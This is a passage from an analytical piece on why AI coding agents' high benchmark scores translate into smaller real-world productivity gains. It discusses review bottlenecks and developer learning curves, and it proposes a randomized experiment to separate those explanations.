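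Stricter human standards could explain part of the gap. Maintainers rejected many test-passing patches in METR's review, and scores are much lower on FrontierCode. Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. At He and colleagues' company, reviews of AI-written changes took about 20% longer but didn't need more rounds of revision, so the delay there may be due more to overloaded reviewers than to worse code.

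If reviewers are overloaded, a better coding agent won't deliver much more software until the rest of the process speeds up. This explanation best fits the gap between the 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases. It is also compatible with very high benchmark scores, because a benchmark task ends when the patch is ready for grading.

Developers may also need time to learn how to use agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, but had doubled by the ninth month. A short trial would miss most of that gain. However, the models improved over the same months, and people who get more done also accumulate more AI use, so we can't tell from the data how much of the increase came from practice.

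To separate some of these explanations, an experiment could randomly assign developers an older or a newer model for several months, in both old and new codebases, and track their work through review to release. If the newer model led to more pull requests but no more releases, a bottleneck in review or release would be the likelier explanation. If it helped only in new codebases, the models would still have trouble with mature software, even if they scored well on benchmarks.
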